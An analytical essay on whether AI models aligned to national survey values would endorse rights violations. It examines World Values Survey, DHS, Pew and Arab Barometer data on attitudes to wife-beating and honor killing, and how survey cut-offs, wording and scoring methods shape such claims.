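# When national majorities endorse rights violations: a test for AI that represents public values

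## What representing a population's values means, and how the objection runs

Cultural alignment is the effort to make an AI model's expressed values match those of a given population, usually as measured by surveys. A representative AI is a model meant to express that population's values. Most of this research uses large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because they can take the same multiple-choice surveys that people take. The hardest cases arise when many people in a country accept something that violates someone else's rights.

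Suppose a developer matches a model to Iraq's survey answers, and a user asks it whether a husband may beat his wife. In June 2018 the World Values Survey asked 1,200 people in Iraq how justifiable it is "for a man to beat his wife", on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). IHSN's *Justifiable* (2023), an entry in the International Household Survey Network's data catalogue, reports that 575 of them (47.9%, unweighted) answered "never justifiable". The other 52.1% chose a higher number. A model that reproduced those answers faithfully would give an answer other than "never" slightly more than half the time. Presumably few supporters of representative AI want that. Avoiding it means revising some part of the case for representation, and people disagree about which part.

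The case for representing a population's values starts with evidence that existing models reflect some populations' views better than others. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked a chat model from the AI company Anthropic 2,556 survey questions. Its answers came closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Researchers call the populations that dominate research and training data WEIRD: Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. On some questions, the model's answers differed sharply even from theirs. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, it gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose that answer. Durmus and colleagues worry that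 such a model will spread one worldview and make people's beliefs more alike. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) add in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that a model fixed to one outlook is of little use to people who don't share it.

### The two surveys

Much of the evidence about contested majorities comes from two quite differently designed surveys. The World Values Survey (WVS) began in 1981 and is repeated about every five years. Its seventh wave, which supplied the Iraqi figures, covered 97,220 people in 66 countries and territories, according to *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, a documentation page from GESIS, a German social-science archive. National teams drew samples meant to represent all resident adults, including non-citizens. In most countries they aimed for a sample statistically equivalent to at least 1,200 randomly drawn people. Most teams interviewed people face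 to face, but Americans answered online or by phone, and the Japanese answered by post. This difference could affect answers to questions where people would rather not tell a stranger the truth. The survey was also limited by language in India, where fieldwork was conducted only in Hindi.

Pew Research Center's *The World's Muslims* (2013) covers a narrower group. It draws on more than 38,000 face-to-face interviews with Muslims in 39 countries and territories, so its figure for Egypt describes only Egyptian Muslims. Pew surveyed 15 sub-Saharan African countries in 2008–2009 and 24 other countries in 2011–2012. It did not survey China, India, Saudi Arabia or Syria, which all have large Muslim populations, because of political sensitivities or security concerns. In Afghanistan, Uzbekistan and Morocco, Pew dropped or changed some questions about sexual behaviour that interviewers judged too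 sensitive. The Afghan sample contains too many men, and the Pakistani sample leaves out areas where 18% of adults live. Margins of error in the later round range from about 3 to 6 percentage points.

The WVS data are closer to "present-day" than Pew's. Wave 7 fieldwork ran from 2017 to 2022, with India added in 2023. Pew's newest interviews date from February 2012, nearly fifteen years ago, and its Afghan interviews took place a decade before the Taliban returned to power. The WVS data are ageing too, and the Iraqi answers are now eight years old. An eighth wave, under way since January 2024, aims to cover more than 80 countries (World Values Survey, 2025).

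### Three kinds of pluralism

The goal of representing a population does not specify what an AI should do when people in that population disagree. Sorensen and colleagues defined three options, which most later work has adopted. A hypothetical example shows how they differ. In one country, 60% of people say grown children should live with their parents until they marry, and 40% say they should not.

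Under distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer as often as the population does. Its target is the country's answer distribution, the share of respondents who chose each answer. If 60% of respondents answered yes to a question and 40% answered no, a model asked the same question in a hundred separate conversations would answer yes in about sixty and no in about forty.

Under steerable pluralism, a user or developer can tell the model to answer from the standpoint of a chosen group. The model should argue yes when told to speak for the 60% and no, just as faithfully, when told to speak for the 40%, giving the reasons people in that group would give. The instruction "Answer as someone from this country" is less clear, because people in the country hold both views. Sorensen and colleagues concede that specifying a population, unlike specifying a strict ethical doctrine, may not determine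 which answer is faithful.

Under Overton pluralism, a model gives all the reasonable answers in one reply. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. The model would explain why some people want grown children to stay at home and why others want them to leave, and its reply could stay the same if the split moved to 80/20. Under the original definition, an answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". Designers can add further restrictions.

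Work on national values mostly uses the first two. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats cultural alignment as a popular use of steerable pluralism. Many studies then compare the steered model's answers with a national distribution of answers. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) sorted the literature by kind of pluralism and by whose opinions set the target. Where the target was a country or region, they found seven studies of steerable pluralism, ten of distributional pluralism and none of Overton pluralism.

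A model can also present a 60/40 split between "yes" and "no" in three ways. It can sample an answer, so each user has a 40% chance of getting "no". It can give the most common answer, so every user gets "yes" and the minority view never appears. Or it can report the split ("about 60% of people there say yes"), which is the only option that doesn't take a side.

For the Iraqi question, this choice determines whether there is a clash at all. "Never justifiable" was the most common single answer, so a model that gives the most common answer would give that one. A model that samples from the responses would give a weaker answer 52% of the time. A model that reports the split would describe the survey accurately, but that wouldn't show what it would advise.

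Models also tend to be better at describing how a group's opinions are distributed than at producing sampled answers that match that distribution. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) asked five models to match the opinions of particular groups, and scored the distance between each model's distribution and the real one (lower is closer). Anthropic's Opus scored 0.226 when it wrote out the percentages and 0.325 when it produced a string of thirty sampled answers. For comparison, giving every option an equal share scored 0.36, and putting all the weight on the group's most common answer scored 0.71. Those models are old now, but *BehaviorBench* (2026) found the same gap in most of the general-purpose models it tested.

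### How studies score closeness

To say that a model is "closer" to one country than another, researchers need a number. Durmus and colleagues used one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020), which used the same distance to compare models with human annotators, gives the formula:

JSD(p, q) = √( ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m) )

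Here p and q are the two answer distributions, m is their average, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far a distribution is from that average. KL(p‖m) is the sum, over all answers, of each answer's share in p multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of its share in p to its share in m. With logarithms to base 2, the distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

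Go back to the 60/40 country and take a model that says yes 90% of the time. The average of the two distributions is 75/25. The population lies 0.078 from that average and the model 0.105. The mean of those is 0.091, its square root is 0.30, and the similarity is therefore 0.70. The same arithmetic for other models gives:

| Model's answers (yes/no) | Similarity to a 60/40 population |
|---|---|
| 60/40 | 1.00 |
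| 50/50 | 0.91 |
| 90/10 | 0.70 |
| 100/0 | 0.51 |
| 0/100 | 0.37 |

A model that always sides with the majority scores much worse on this measure than one that tosses a coin. So a high score means the model reproduces disagreement rather than deferring to majorities.

For a whole survey, Durmus and colleagues compute the similarity on each question and take the plain average, so a question about living with one's parents counts as much as one about beating one's wife. If the Iraqi answers on wife-beating are collapsed into "never" and "anything higher", a model that always says "never" scores 0.43 on that question, slightly below the 0.46 for one that always gives a higher answer. Either result would barely change the survey score, because falling from a perfect match to 0.43 on one of 2,556 questions lowers the average by only about 0.0002. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of how well models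 match Asian public opinion, still uses a closely related measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (the distance before taking the square root).

A model can also score perfectly at the national level while misrepresenting the groups within the nation. Wu and Bodhwani give an invented example with two equally large groups, one 80% in favour of an option and the other 20% in favour. A model that swaps the two groups' opinions still matches the national total of 50% exactly. This matters for the rights cases because the people at risk (wives, converts, gay people) are only part of the population, and the total may hide their views.

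### The objection

The objection needs a standard for what counts as a rights violation. Several studies use the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (UDHR), which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1948, when the UN had 58 member states. For example, *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) tests model answers against the UDHR and against regional charters from Southeast Asia, the Arab world and Africa.

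Write X for some practice that violates a right on that list. The argument then runs:

1. An AI should express the values of the population it serves.
2. In some populations, the majority endorses X.
3. So an AI that serves such a population should endorse X.
4. But no AI should endorse X.

Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other. To avoid the contradiction, one must reject premise 1, 2 or 4, or deny that line 3 follows.

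Kazeev and Phan (2026) make a recent version of this objection in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*. Their examples include acceptance of wife-beating, majority support in several Muslim-majority countries for sharia penalties including death for leaving Islam, and national majorities that reject homosexuality. They argue that a system that follows the actual distribution of human preferences must either enforce such norms where they dominate or override them centrally: "There is no neutral pluralistic middle option at the level of substance."

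The strength of the argument depends on the kind of pluralism. It applies to distributional pluralism even without a majority, because if 30% of a population endorses X, a faithful model endorses X in 30% of its answers. Sorensen and colleagues list this as a limitation, since the model will often express common opinions even when they are harmful. A steerable model told to speak for a country and give that country's most common answer endorses X only where X is the most common answer. An Overton-pluralistic model never endorses X in its own voice, but it may present X as one reasonable view among others if enough people hold it and no further restriction rules it out.

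The replies dispute different steps of the argument. Some, including Kazeev and Phan themselves, reject premise 1 as it stands and would let an AI adapt to local values only where this doesn't violate fixed standards. Others keep premise 1 but add a rights floor, a fixed set of rights that a model may not endorse violating, whatever a majority thinks. Researchers who only measure whose opinions a model resembles may never have asserted premise 1. Durmus and colleagues, for example, write that they "do not make definitive claims about ideal levels of cultural representation."

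Premise 2 is a claim about surveys, so a critic can challenge it by checking the questionnaires and the data. Respondents may have chosen an answer weaker than endorsement. The majority may be a majority only of one religious group, or only of those who said yes to an earlier question. The interviews may be too old to reflect current views. A critic has to make these objections case by case, because survey figures that don't support the premise for one country and practice may support it for another.

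Another reply is to accept both premises but deny that line 3 follows, because expressing a population's values is different from endorsing them. A model that reports Iraqis' answers to an Iraqi user expresses something about their values, and it can do this without advising anyone to act on them.

The remaining option is to reject premise 4, which means holding that a people has the right to decide its own values and that a developer in another country has no standing to overrule them, even on X.

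## Wife-beating in the World Values Survey

The Iraqi answers came from an item that researchers cite as Q189, its number in the World Values Survey's wave 7 questionnaire. The interviewer shows the respondent a card with a ten-point scale and reads out nineteen actions. For each one, the respondent says whether it can "always be justified, never be justified, or something in between". Dodging a fare on public transport is second on the list, and "For a man to beat his wife" is thirteenth, after euthanasia and before parents beating children. Only the two ends of the scale have labels, so each respondent decides what a 2 or a 4 means. Interviewers record "don't know" only if the respondent volunteers it.

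### Where acceptance starts

Tajikistan is the clearest example of how much depends on those unlabelled numbers. The survey interviewed 1,200 people there in 2020, and IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024) gives the unweighted counts:

| Answer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (never justifiable) | 272 | 22.7% |
| 2 | 598 | 49.8% |
| 3 | 180 | 15.0% |
| 4 | 65 | 5.4% |
| 5 | 44 | 3.7% |
| 6 | 29 | 2.4% |
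| 7 | 4 | 0.3% |
| 8 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 9 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 10 (always justifiable) | 0 | 0% |

If every answer from 2 to 10 counts as acceptance, 77.3% of these people accept wife-beating. If only 3 to 10 counts, which leaves out the 598 people who chose 2, acceptance falls to 27.5%, no longer a majority. If only 6 to 10 counts, the upper half of the scale, it falls to 3.4%.

The strict reading has some support, because the card offered an unconditional "never" and 928 people did not choose it. If a husband may beat his wife on rare occasions, and he decides when, she doesn't have a right not to be beaten. But a person who rates wife-beating at 2 on a scale that runs to "always justifiable" is mostly condemning it, and some people avoid the ends of any scale. A 2 shows that someone didn't rule the practice out, but it is weak evidence that they endorse it, and premise 2 of the objection is about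 endorsement.

The next table applies three cut-offs to Tajikistan and ten other countries. The figures come from IHSN's wave 7 entries for Armenia, Cyprus, Ecuador, Indonesia, Taiwan, Pakistan, Czechia, Lebanon, Iraq and the Philippines. Each figure is the share of everyone interviewed, including the few who gave no answer. IHSN warns that such raw counts are not estimates for the whole population, so small differences between countries mean little.

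| Country and year | "Never" | 2–10 | 3–10 | 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armenia, 2021 | 92.3% | 7.4% | 5.4% | 1.1% |
| Cyprus, 2019 | 88.9% | 10.0% | 7.1% | 2.8% |
| Ecuador, 2018 | 78.6% | 21.1% | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Indonesia, 2018 | 78.3% | 21.6% | 13.3% | 4.3% |
| Taiwan, 2019 | 72.9% | 27.1% | 15.5% | 1.2% |
| Pakistan, 2018 | 71.0% | 26.6% | 19.1% | 7.4% |
| Czechia, 2022 | 63.8% | 35.8% | 23.4% | 6.7% |
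| Lebanon, 2018 | 54.3% | 45.3% | 26.2% | 5.0% |
| Iraq, 2018 | 47.9% | 52.1% | 38.3% | 11.8% |
| Philippines, 2019 | 46.6% | 53.3% | 44.1% | 22.5% |
| Tajikistan, 2020 | 22.7% | 77.3% | 27.5% | 3.4% |

In three of the eleven countries, a majority accepts wife-beating if answers of 2 or higher count as acceptance. None of the eleven has a majority if the cut-off is 3, so those three majorities depend on the people who chose 2. The wave covered 66 countries and territories, so others may have a majority at the higher cut-offs.

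The cut-off also changes which country looks worst. Tajikistan has a much higher share than the Philippines when answers of 2 and above are counted, but at 6 and above the Philippine share is more than six times the Tajik share. In the Philippines, 107 people (8.9% of the sample) chose "always justifiable", while nobody in Tajikistan did. Taiwan and Pakistan have about the same share at the first cut-off but very different shares at the last.

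The countries also don't sort neatly into Western and non-Western. Czechs were less likely to say "never" than Pakistanis or Indonesians. New Zealand does belong near the Armenian end, at least on older data. Wave 6 asked the same question on the same scale, and IHSN's *World Values Survey 2011, Wave 6* (2021) reports that 824 New Zealand answers from 2011–12 had an average of 1.30 and a standard deviation of 1.29. With an average that low, few answers can have been above 1, and the standard deviation implies that some of those were far above it. Together, the two figures mean that at least 86% answered "never".

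The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) used this item to produce a widely quoted global figure. Its press release, *A Decade of Stagnation* (2023), announced that 25% of people "believe it is justified for a man to beat his wife". The figure comes from UNDP's Gender Social Norms Index, which pools answers from 91 countries with 85% of the world's population. UNDP's *2023 Gender Social Norms Index (GSNI)* (2023) states that the answers come from survey waves 5, 6 and 7, so some date back to 2005.

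That figure almost certainly counts every answer from 2 upwards. The share answering 6–10 is below 25% in all eleven countries above, and below 8% in nine of them, so a worldwide 25% would be very hard to reach by counting only those answers. The shares answering 2–10 run from 7% to 77% and could easily produce it. If the figure does include every answer from 2 upwards, UNDP's wording is too strong, because the people it describes declined to say "never" and many of them may have chosen 2.

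### Five reasons instead of a scale

The other large source is the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), a programme of national household surveys, mostly in low- and middle-income countries. A woman aged 15 to 49 counts as accepting wife-beating if she says a husband is justified in hitting or beating his wife for at least one of five specific reasons: burning the food, neglecting the children, arguing with him, refusing sex, or leaving the house without his knowledge. Our World in Data's *Share of women who believe a husband is justified in beating his wife* (2025) gives this definition. The UN's AIDS programme, UNAIDS, applies a similar measure to men as well in *Attitudes towards violence against women*.

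UNICEF, the UN children's agency, asks much the same question in its own household surveys. In Tajikistan in 2005, the interviewer first told the woman, "Sometimes a husband is annoyed or angered by things that his wife does," and then read her the list of situations (World Bank, 2011).

Results vary widely between countries. *Globalism and "Wife-Beating"*, a blog post from the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, compares urban women in countries with at least two surveys. In Guinea, 89.5% accepted at least one reason for wife-beating. In Peru and Colombia fewer than 5% did, and the lowest figure outside Latin America was 9.5%, in the Philippines. Rural women's figures were slightly higher. The post is undated, but it refers to the Hollywood sexual assault scandals as recent news, so it dates from around 2017 or 2018. The DHS series now runs to 2023.

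Acceptance fell over time in Egypt, Jordan, most of English-speaking Africa and many French-speaking African countries. It rose in Cambodia and Indonesia, and the Center for Global Development saw no clear fall in India or Bangladesh. MPR News' *Alarming number of women think spousal abuse is sometimes OK*, a report from American public radio, cites World Bank figures for the share of women who thought a husband could beat his wife. In Nigeria, that share fell from 44% to 21% between 2003 and 2013. Over a similar period, it fell from 39% to 10% in Benin and from 11% to 3% in Haiti. A model trained to match the views of Benin's women at the start of that period would have overstated their acceptance of wife-beating almost fourfold by the end.

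The DHS measure also has a cut-off, since it counts respondents as accepting wife-beating if they say "yes" to any one of five reasons. *Prevalence and determinants of wife-beating in Bangladesh*, which draws on a national survey of more than 64,000 women, breaks the answers down by reason. Among rural women aged 15 to 19, 15.3% thought a beating justified if a wife argues with her husband, 11% if she neglects the children, 10.2% if she goes out without telling him, 7.9% if she refuses sex and 5.6% if she burns the food. The share who accepted at least one reason was 19.9%. The five figures add up to 50%, so women in this group who accepted any reason accepted about 2.5 on average. The combined figure alone doesn't show that far fewer of them accepted burning the food as a reason than accepted arguing.

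The most striking difference between the two surveys is in the Philippines. It had one of the lowest DHS figures, 9.5%, yet more than half of Filipinos in the World Values Survey chose an answer above "never". A higher cut-off narrows the gap but doesn't close it, since 22.5% chose 6 or higher. The World Values Survey also included men, but that can't be the whole explanation, because MPR News lists the Philippines among the countries where large shares of women called wife-beating acceptable in wave 6.

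The wording probably accounts for much of the gap. Someone who thinks a husband may hit a wife who has been unfaithful, but not one who burns dinner, can truthfully answer 4 on the scale and "no" to all five reasons. Conversely, a woman may answer "never" about wife-beating in general but, when asked about a mother who neglects her children, say that a husband would be justified. The DHS wording is also "hitting or beating", which includes a single slap, while the wording in Q189 is only "beat". The surveys also differ in year and age range, and the 9.5% covers only urban women.

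A developer building a representative AI has no single distribution of Filipino answers on wife-beating to match. Filipinos are evenly split on the practice in the World Values Survey but overwhelmingly reject it in the DHS.

### Women's answers and men's

In the World Values Survey, men are more accepting of wife-beating than women. MPR News reports that in wave 6, at least a third of men said it could be acceptable in 29 countries, and at least a third of women said so in 19. Among women, acceptance was 96% in Rwanda and about two-thirds in India and South Africa, compared with about one in five in Germany and one in ten in the United States. These percentages seem to count any answer above "never", so they are ambiguous in the same way as the Tajik 77%.

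Afrobarometer, a network that surveys public opinion across Africa, found the same difference between the sexes in 34 countries. Its respondents chose from verbal answers instead of a numerical scale. While 71% said wife-beating is "never justified", 28% said it is "sometimes" or "always" justified. Among women, 24% gave one of the latter two answers, and the share was larger among men.

The DHS show the reverse. When the Center for Global Development compared men with urban women, a smaller share of men accepted at least one reason in every country except the Dominican Republic, Colombia, Mozambique, Lesotho and Kenya. The Center suggests that women who have been beaten may have come to see beatings as deserved, or that men may be quicker to give the answer they think they ought to give. Neither explains why men are more accepting in the other two surveys. The five reasons may matter here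 as well. They are all rules about a wife's duties, and women who have been taught those rules, and may enforce them on daughters and daughters-in-law, could find them easier to accept than an open-ended permission for men to beat their wives.

### Do adapted preferences count?

Many women accept wife-beating even though it endangers them. Some philosophers conclude that these women's survey answers shouldn't carry much weight. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox that can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called a preference adaptive when it shifts to fit what a person can get, through a process the person neither chooses nor notices. The fox would want the grapes again if they came within reach, so its indifference is no evidence that it is well off without them.

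Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to women's lives in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Vasanti, one of the women she describes, stayed for years with an abusive husband in India and seems to have regarded abuse as painful but part of a woman's lot. Nussbaum argues that governments should secure a list of central capabilities, including bodily integrity, for everyone, rather than decide what they owe such women from the women's existing preferences. Applied to surveys, the argument is that a woman who cannot safely leave, and whose neighbours would side with her husband, has strong reasons to come to accept being beaten. Her answer on Q189 then reflects her situation as much as her values, and a model that repeats it uses an effect of the violence to justify the violence.

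Several findings fit this account. Afrobarometer found that acceptance was especially widespread among people with no formal education. A World Bank report cited by MPR News found that women accept spousal abuse less in countries with laws against domestic violence. And if women's answers depend on their options, we would expect large falls within a decade, like Benin's, as those options improve. But these findings would look much the same if women had been persuaded by new arguments or had learned which answer educated people approve of. Governments may also be more willing to pass laws against domestic violence where attitudes have already changed.

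Critics reply that discounting women's stated views is itself disrespectful. The philosopher Uma Narayan argued in "Minds of Their Own" (2002) that Western writers too easily picture women in other cultures as dupes of patriarchy. Many of those women know exactly how a custom harms them, dislike parts of it, and bargain for what they can get within it. Telling such a woman that her answer doesn't count means claiming to know her mind better than she does. The discounting is also selective, because everybody forms preferences under constraints, yet few people propose to discount Swedes' survey answers on the grounds that Swedish society shaped them.

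This reply is persuasive about a woman's decisions in her own life. It has less force here because Q189 asks when "a man" may beat "his wife", not what a woman would accept in her own marriage. The question covers every wife in the country, including those who answered "never". One can take a woman's opinion seriously and still deny that it settles what may be done to other women.

The adaptive-preference argument does not apply to men, since a husband who approves of wife-beating hasn't resigned himself to being beaten. If a developer excluded all women's answers from Afrobarometer's data as adapted, acceptance would rise above 28%, because men are more accepting than women. If the developer excluded only the women who said yes, acceptance would fall, but the developer would then be choosing which answers to believe by whether they were the right ones. Nussbaum openly relies on such a standard.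 A developer who does the same is applying a fixed standard to the survey and no longer deriving the model's view from it.

### What people will tell an interviewer

All of this assumes that people said what they thought. On sensitive subjects, people often give the answer they expect the listener to approve of, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. This could raise or lower the reported approval of wife-beating. A man may play down his approval when talking to an educated interviewer from the capital, and a woman may play down her disapproval if her mother-in-law is in the next room.

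*A Survey Experiment of Women's Attitudes About Intimate Partner Violence Against Women* examined the second possibility, among other questions, by putting differently worded versions of the 2007 Bangladeshi DHS questions to 496 women in six villages. The study took place in rural Bangladesh because it is a patriarchal setting where over 40% of women report physical violence by a partner. One aim was to find out whether women who privately disagree with the norm still say they accept it. If many do, high DHS figures partly measure what women believe they are supposed to say. This would matter to a developer because a model matched to those answers would repeat the norm to people who were only pretending to hold it.

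Translation adds further uncertainty. Interviewers in dozens of languages need a word for "beat" that means neither a light slap nor an attempt to kill, and a word for "justified" that doesn't suggest "understandable". When the Center for Global Development found higher acceptance in French-speaking Africa than in English-speaking Africa, it asked whether the difference was real or whether people had understood the questions differently. The same doubt applies to Tajikistan, where half the sample chose 2, compared with 2% to 19% in the other ten countries in the table. The counts can't show whether people in Tajikistan really do cluster around "almost never" or whether the translated scale, or the way interviewers explained it, led them to that answer.

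Researchers can estimate this kind of bias by asking indirectly. In a list experiment, half the respondents, chosen at random, hear four harmless statements and say only how many they agree with. The other half hear the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "a husband may beat his wife". Suppose the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.2. The difference of 0.4 means that about 40% agree with the sensitive statement, though no individual has admitted it. If only 25% say yes when asked directly, about 15% of respondents were hiding their approval.

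In a national sample of 1,200, with answers that typically vary by about one statement, a list experiment has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, compared with 3 for a direct question. It would also be hard to run on a ten-point scale. Q189 and the five DHS reasons are direct questions, so their results alone can't show how much people hid their views, or in which direction.

### Three models from the same answers

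Suppose a developer sets these doubts aside and builds a model on Q189 as it stands. The developer still has to turn a distribution into a reply. Besides sampling an answer or giving the commonest one, the model could give the average:

| Country | Chance that a sampled answer is above "never" | Commonest answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tajikistan | 77% | 2 | 2.3 |
| Iraq | 52% | 1 ("never") | 2.6 |
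| Philippines | 53% | 1 ("never") | 3.4 |

In the Philippines, as in Iraq, "never" is the most common answer, although most people's answers were spread over the other nine numbers. If the only options had been "never" and "sometimes or always", the most common answer would have been "sometimes or always". So a developer who follows the most common answer lets the format of the questionnaire decide whether the model condemns wife-beating.

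The sampling model is the most faithful of the three and the most alarming. When representing the Philippines, it would answer that wife-beating is "always justifiable" in about one conversation in eleven. When representing Tajikistan, it would never give that answer, but it would give a rating above 5 in about one conversation in twenty-nine.

Averaging removes the extremes, but it can produce a view that few people hold. The Philippine average of 3.4 rounds to 3, which 6.2% of the sample chose. The average combines a large group who said "never" with a smaller group near the top of the scale. The Tajik average describes its sample better because it rounds to 2, the answer half of respondents gave.

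Even for Tajikistan, a 2 is an acceptable answer only in a multiple-choice test, like the one Zhou and colleagues gave five models. A woman who asks a chatbot whether her husband had the right to hit her needs an answer in words. "Almost never" implies that there are exceptions and leaves her wondering whether her case is one. "It's wrong, though some people here would excuse it" also expresses a 2, but it makes clear that she was wronged. The survey data can't show which answer is faithful, because the number 2 on the card has no label.

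## Honor killing in Pew's survey of Muslims

In an honor killing, relatives kill someone who has allegedly brought shame on the family. In 2011–2012, Pew Research Center asked Muslims about the practice in 23 countries and territories, none in sub-Saharan Africa. Interviewers said that some people think relatives are justified in killing a woman to protect the family's honor if she "engages in premarital sex or adultery". Respondents then said whether they personally felt this was often, sometimes, rarely or never justified. Every answer had a label, unlike on the World Values Survey's ten-point card. Respondents had just answered the same question about a man.

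In 14 of the 23 places, at least half said killing a woman was never justified. The table gives the answers, in percent, for 13 of the 23. An asterisk marks a country where interviewers used different wording.

| Muslims in | Woman: never | Rarely | Sometimes | Often | Man: never | Man: sometimes or often |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq* | 22 | 11 | 16 | 44 | 33 | 38 |
| Afghanistan* | 24 | 14 | 23 | 37 | 24 | 59 |
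| Jordan | 34 | 23 | 20 | 21 | 81 | 5 |
| Lebanon | 45 | 11 | 18 | 23 | 55 | 28 |
| Pakistan | 45 | 5 | 10 | 31 | 48 | 34 |
| Egypt | 31 | 23 | 20 | 18 | 41 | 12 |
| Palestinian territories | 44 | 11 | 10 | 27 | 46 | 33 |
| Bangladesh | 34 | 23 | 21 | 15 | 38 | 35 |
| Tunisia | 57 | 10 | 8 | 20 | 62 | 21 |
| Turkey | 68 | 9 | 11 | 7 | 68 | 16 |
| Uzbekistan* | 60 | 21 | 10 | 2 | 46 | 28 |
| Morocco | 65 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 64 | 11 |
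| Indonesia | 82 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 82 | 6 |

### How many majorities there are

Pew reported that majorities condone honor killings of women in only two countries, Afghanistan and Iraq, where 60% in each answered "sometimes" or "often". If "rarely" is also counted, Jordan (64%), Egypt (61%), Bangladesh (59%) and Lebanon (52%) have majorities too, for a total of six. If only "often" is counted, no country has a majority, and the highest share is 44%, in Iraq. Fewer than half answered "never" in nine places, which are the six countries above plus Pakistan, the Palestinian territories and Tajikistan. In the last three, enough people gave no answer that neither "never" nor the other answers combined reached half.

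A journalist could accurately write either that at least half of Muslims reject honor killings of women in most countries surveyed, or that fewer than half rule them out in nine of 23 countries.

The right count depends on the claim. Someone who answers "rarely" is saying that relatives may sometimes kill a woman over sex, so six is the right count if the claim is that most people deny her an unconditional right to life. But that person also condemns most honor killings, so two is closer if premise 2 of the objection means that a majority endorses the practice.

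### Killing men

Pew compares the sexes using only the "never" answers. The largest gap is in Jordan, where 81% of Muslims said that killing a man was never justified and 34% said so of a woman. Almost all Jordanian Muslims (96%) called sex outside marriage immoral, so the gap does not reflect leniency about men's sex lives. But many more of them accepted death as the penalty for a woman than for a man.

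In Egypt, the share who said honor killing was never justified differed by only 10 points depending on whether the victim was a woman or a man. But 38% thought killing a woman was sometimes or often justified, compared with 12% for a man. The most common answer about killing a man was "rarely", at 45%.

Elsewhere the two sets of answers are mostly close, including in Pakistan. But over 90% of the honor crime victims recorded there in 2015 were female. Aksoy and Szekely (2025), in *Making Sense of Honor Killings*, cite a Pakistani human rights organisation that recorded 1,096 female and 88 male victims that year. A model matched to Pakistani opinion would treat the sexes almost alike on honor killing despite this difference.

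### The wording in Afghanistan and Iraq

In Afghanistan, Iraq and Uzbekistan, interviewers asked about a woman who "brings dishonor to her family", without mentioning sex. Pew discloses the altered wording in a note to its full results, but its summary describes the Afghan and Iraqi majorities as condoning the killing of women for premarital sex or adultery. Those are the only two majorities in Pew's count.

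The change could push answers either way. "Dishonor" can include refusing a marriage or running away from home, so someone who would approve of killing only for adultery might answer "sometimes" to the altered question but "often" to the standard one. But the altered question also presupposes that the woman has damaged her family and lets respondents imagine the worst case, both of which would make "never" harder to choose.

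In Uzbekistan, where the altered wording was used, only 12% thought killing a woman was sometimes or often justified, so the wording doesn't produce a majority by itself. The Uzbek answers do suggest that it changed what people had in mind. Uzbeks were more willing to accept the killing of a man (28%), while opinions about men and women were nearly identical in the rest of Central Asia. Perhaps Uzbeks were thinking of other ways a man can disgrace his family, such as crime.

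This makes it unsafe to rank Iraq against Jordan, where 41% answered "sometimes" or "often" to a narrower question, because some of the 19-point gap may be due to the wording. But the difference in wording does little to weaken the objection for Iraq or Afghanistan. Killing a woman for "dishonor" violates her right to life as much as killing her for adultery does, and the broader term could put more women at risk.

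### Later surveys

Arab Barometer (2019), a research network that polls people across the Arab world, studied attitudes to honor killing with a list experiment, which lets people hide which items they agree with. One group heard a list of four behaviours, which were a husband divorcing his wife, marriage of girls under 16, abortion of an unwanted child, and suicide. Another group heard the same four plus "honor killings".

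News outlets reported the results as ordinary percentages. The Jerusalem Post's *‘Honor killing’ more acceptable in Arab world than homosexuality* says 27% of Algerians and 25% of Moroccans found honor killings acceptable. Gay Sonoma's *Honor Killings More Acceptable than Being Gay in Arab Nations, Study Says* gives 21% for Jordan, 14% for Sudan and about 8% for the Palestinian territories. If these figures come from the list experiment, as the questionnaire suggests, each is a difference between two groups' averages. The network conducted more than 25,000 interviews in eleven places and split most samples into three groups, so each group had roughly 760 people. If the standard deviation of answers was about one item, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. The true Palestinian figure could then be zero, and the order of Algeria, Morocco and Jordan is unreliable.

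None of these figures is near a majority, but they fit poorly with Pew's. Jordan falls from 41% answering "sometimes" or "often" to 21%, and the Palestinian territories from 37% to about 8%. Morocco rises from 11% to 25%. It had the highest share of "never" answers among Pew's Arab countries, yet it has the second-highest approval in the later reports. Attitudes may have changed in seven years, and the later wording, "honor killings" with no stated offence, differs from Pew's. Morocco also had the highest share who gave Pew no answer, 17%, and some of them may have approved but been unwilling to tell an interviewer.

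The later survey can't update the Iraqi result, because it asked Iraqis and Egyptians about female genital mutilation instead of honor killing. It also didn't cover Afghanistan, which is outside the Arab world. The evidence for both of Pew's majorities therefore comes only from the 2011–2012 interviews. Arab Barometer's *Gender-based Violence Report*, based on its 2023–2024 survey, covers whether people think such violence has risen or fallen, which doesn't show whether they approve of it.

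Pew didn't cover Kuwait, but *Who Supports Honor-Based Violence in the Middle East?* (2018) describes a national telephone survey of 1,050 adult citizens there. The survey used short invented cases and a random order of questions to reduce the pressure to give a socially approved answer. Half of respondents agreed that physical violence is justified as punishment for a woman's adultery, and a third said they would support a law permitting it. "Violence" includes beatings, so neither figure measures support for killing. The gap between the figures also matters to a developer, because many people who excuse an act don't want the law to allow it.

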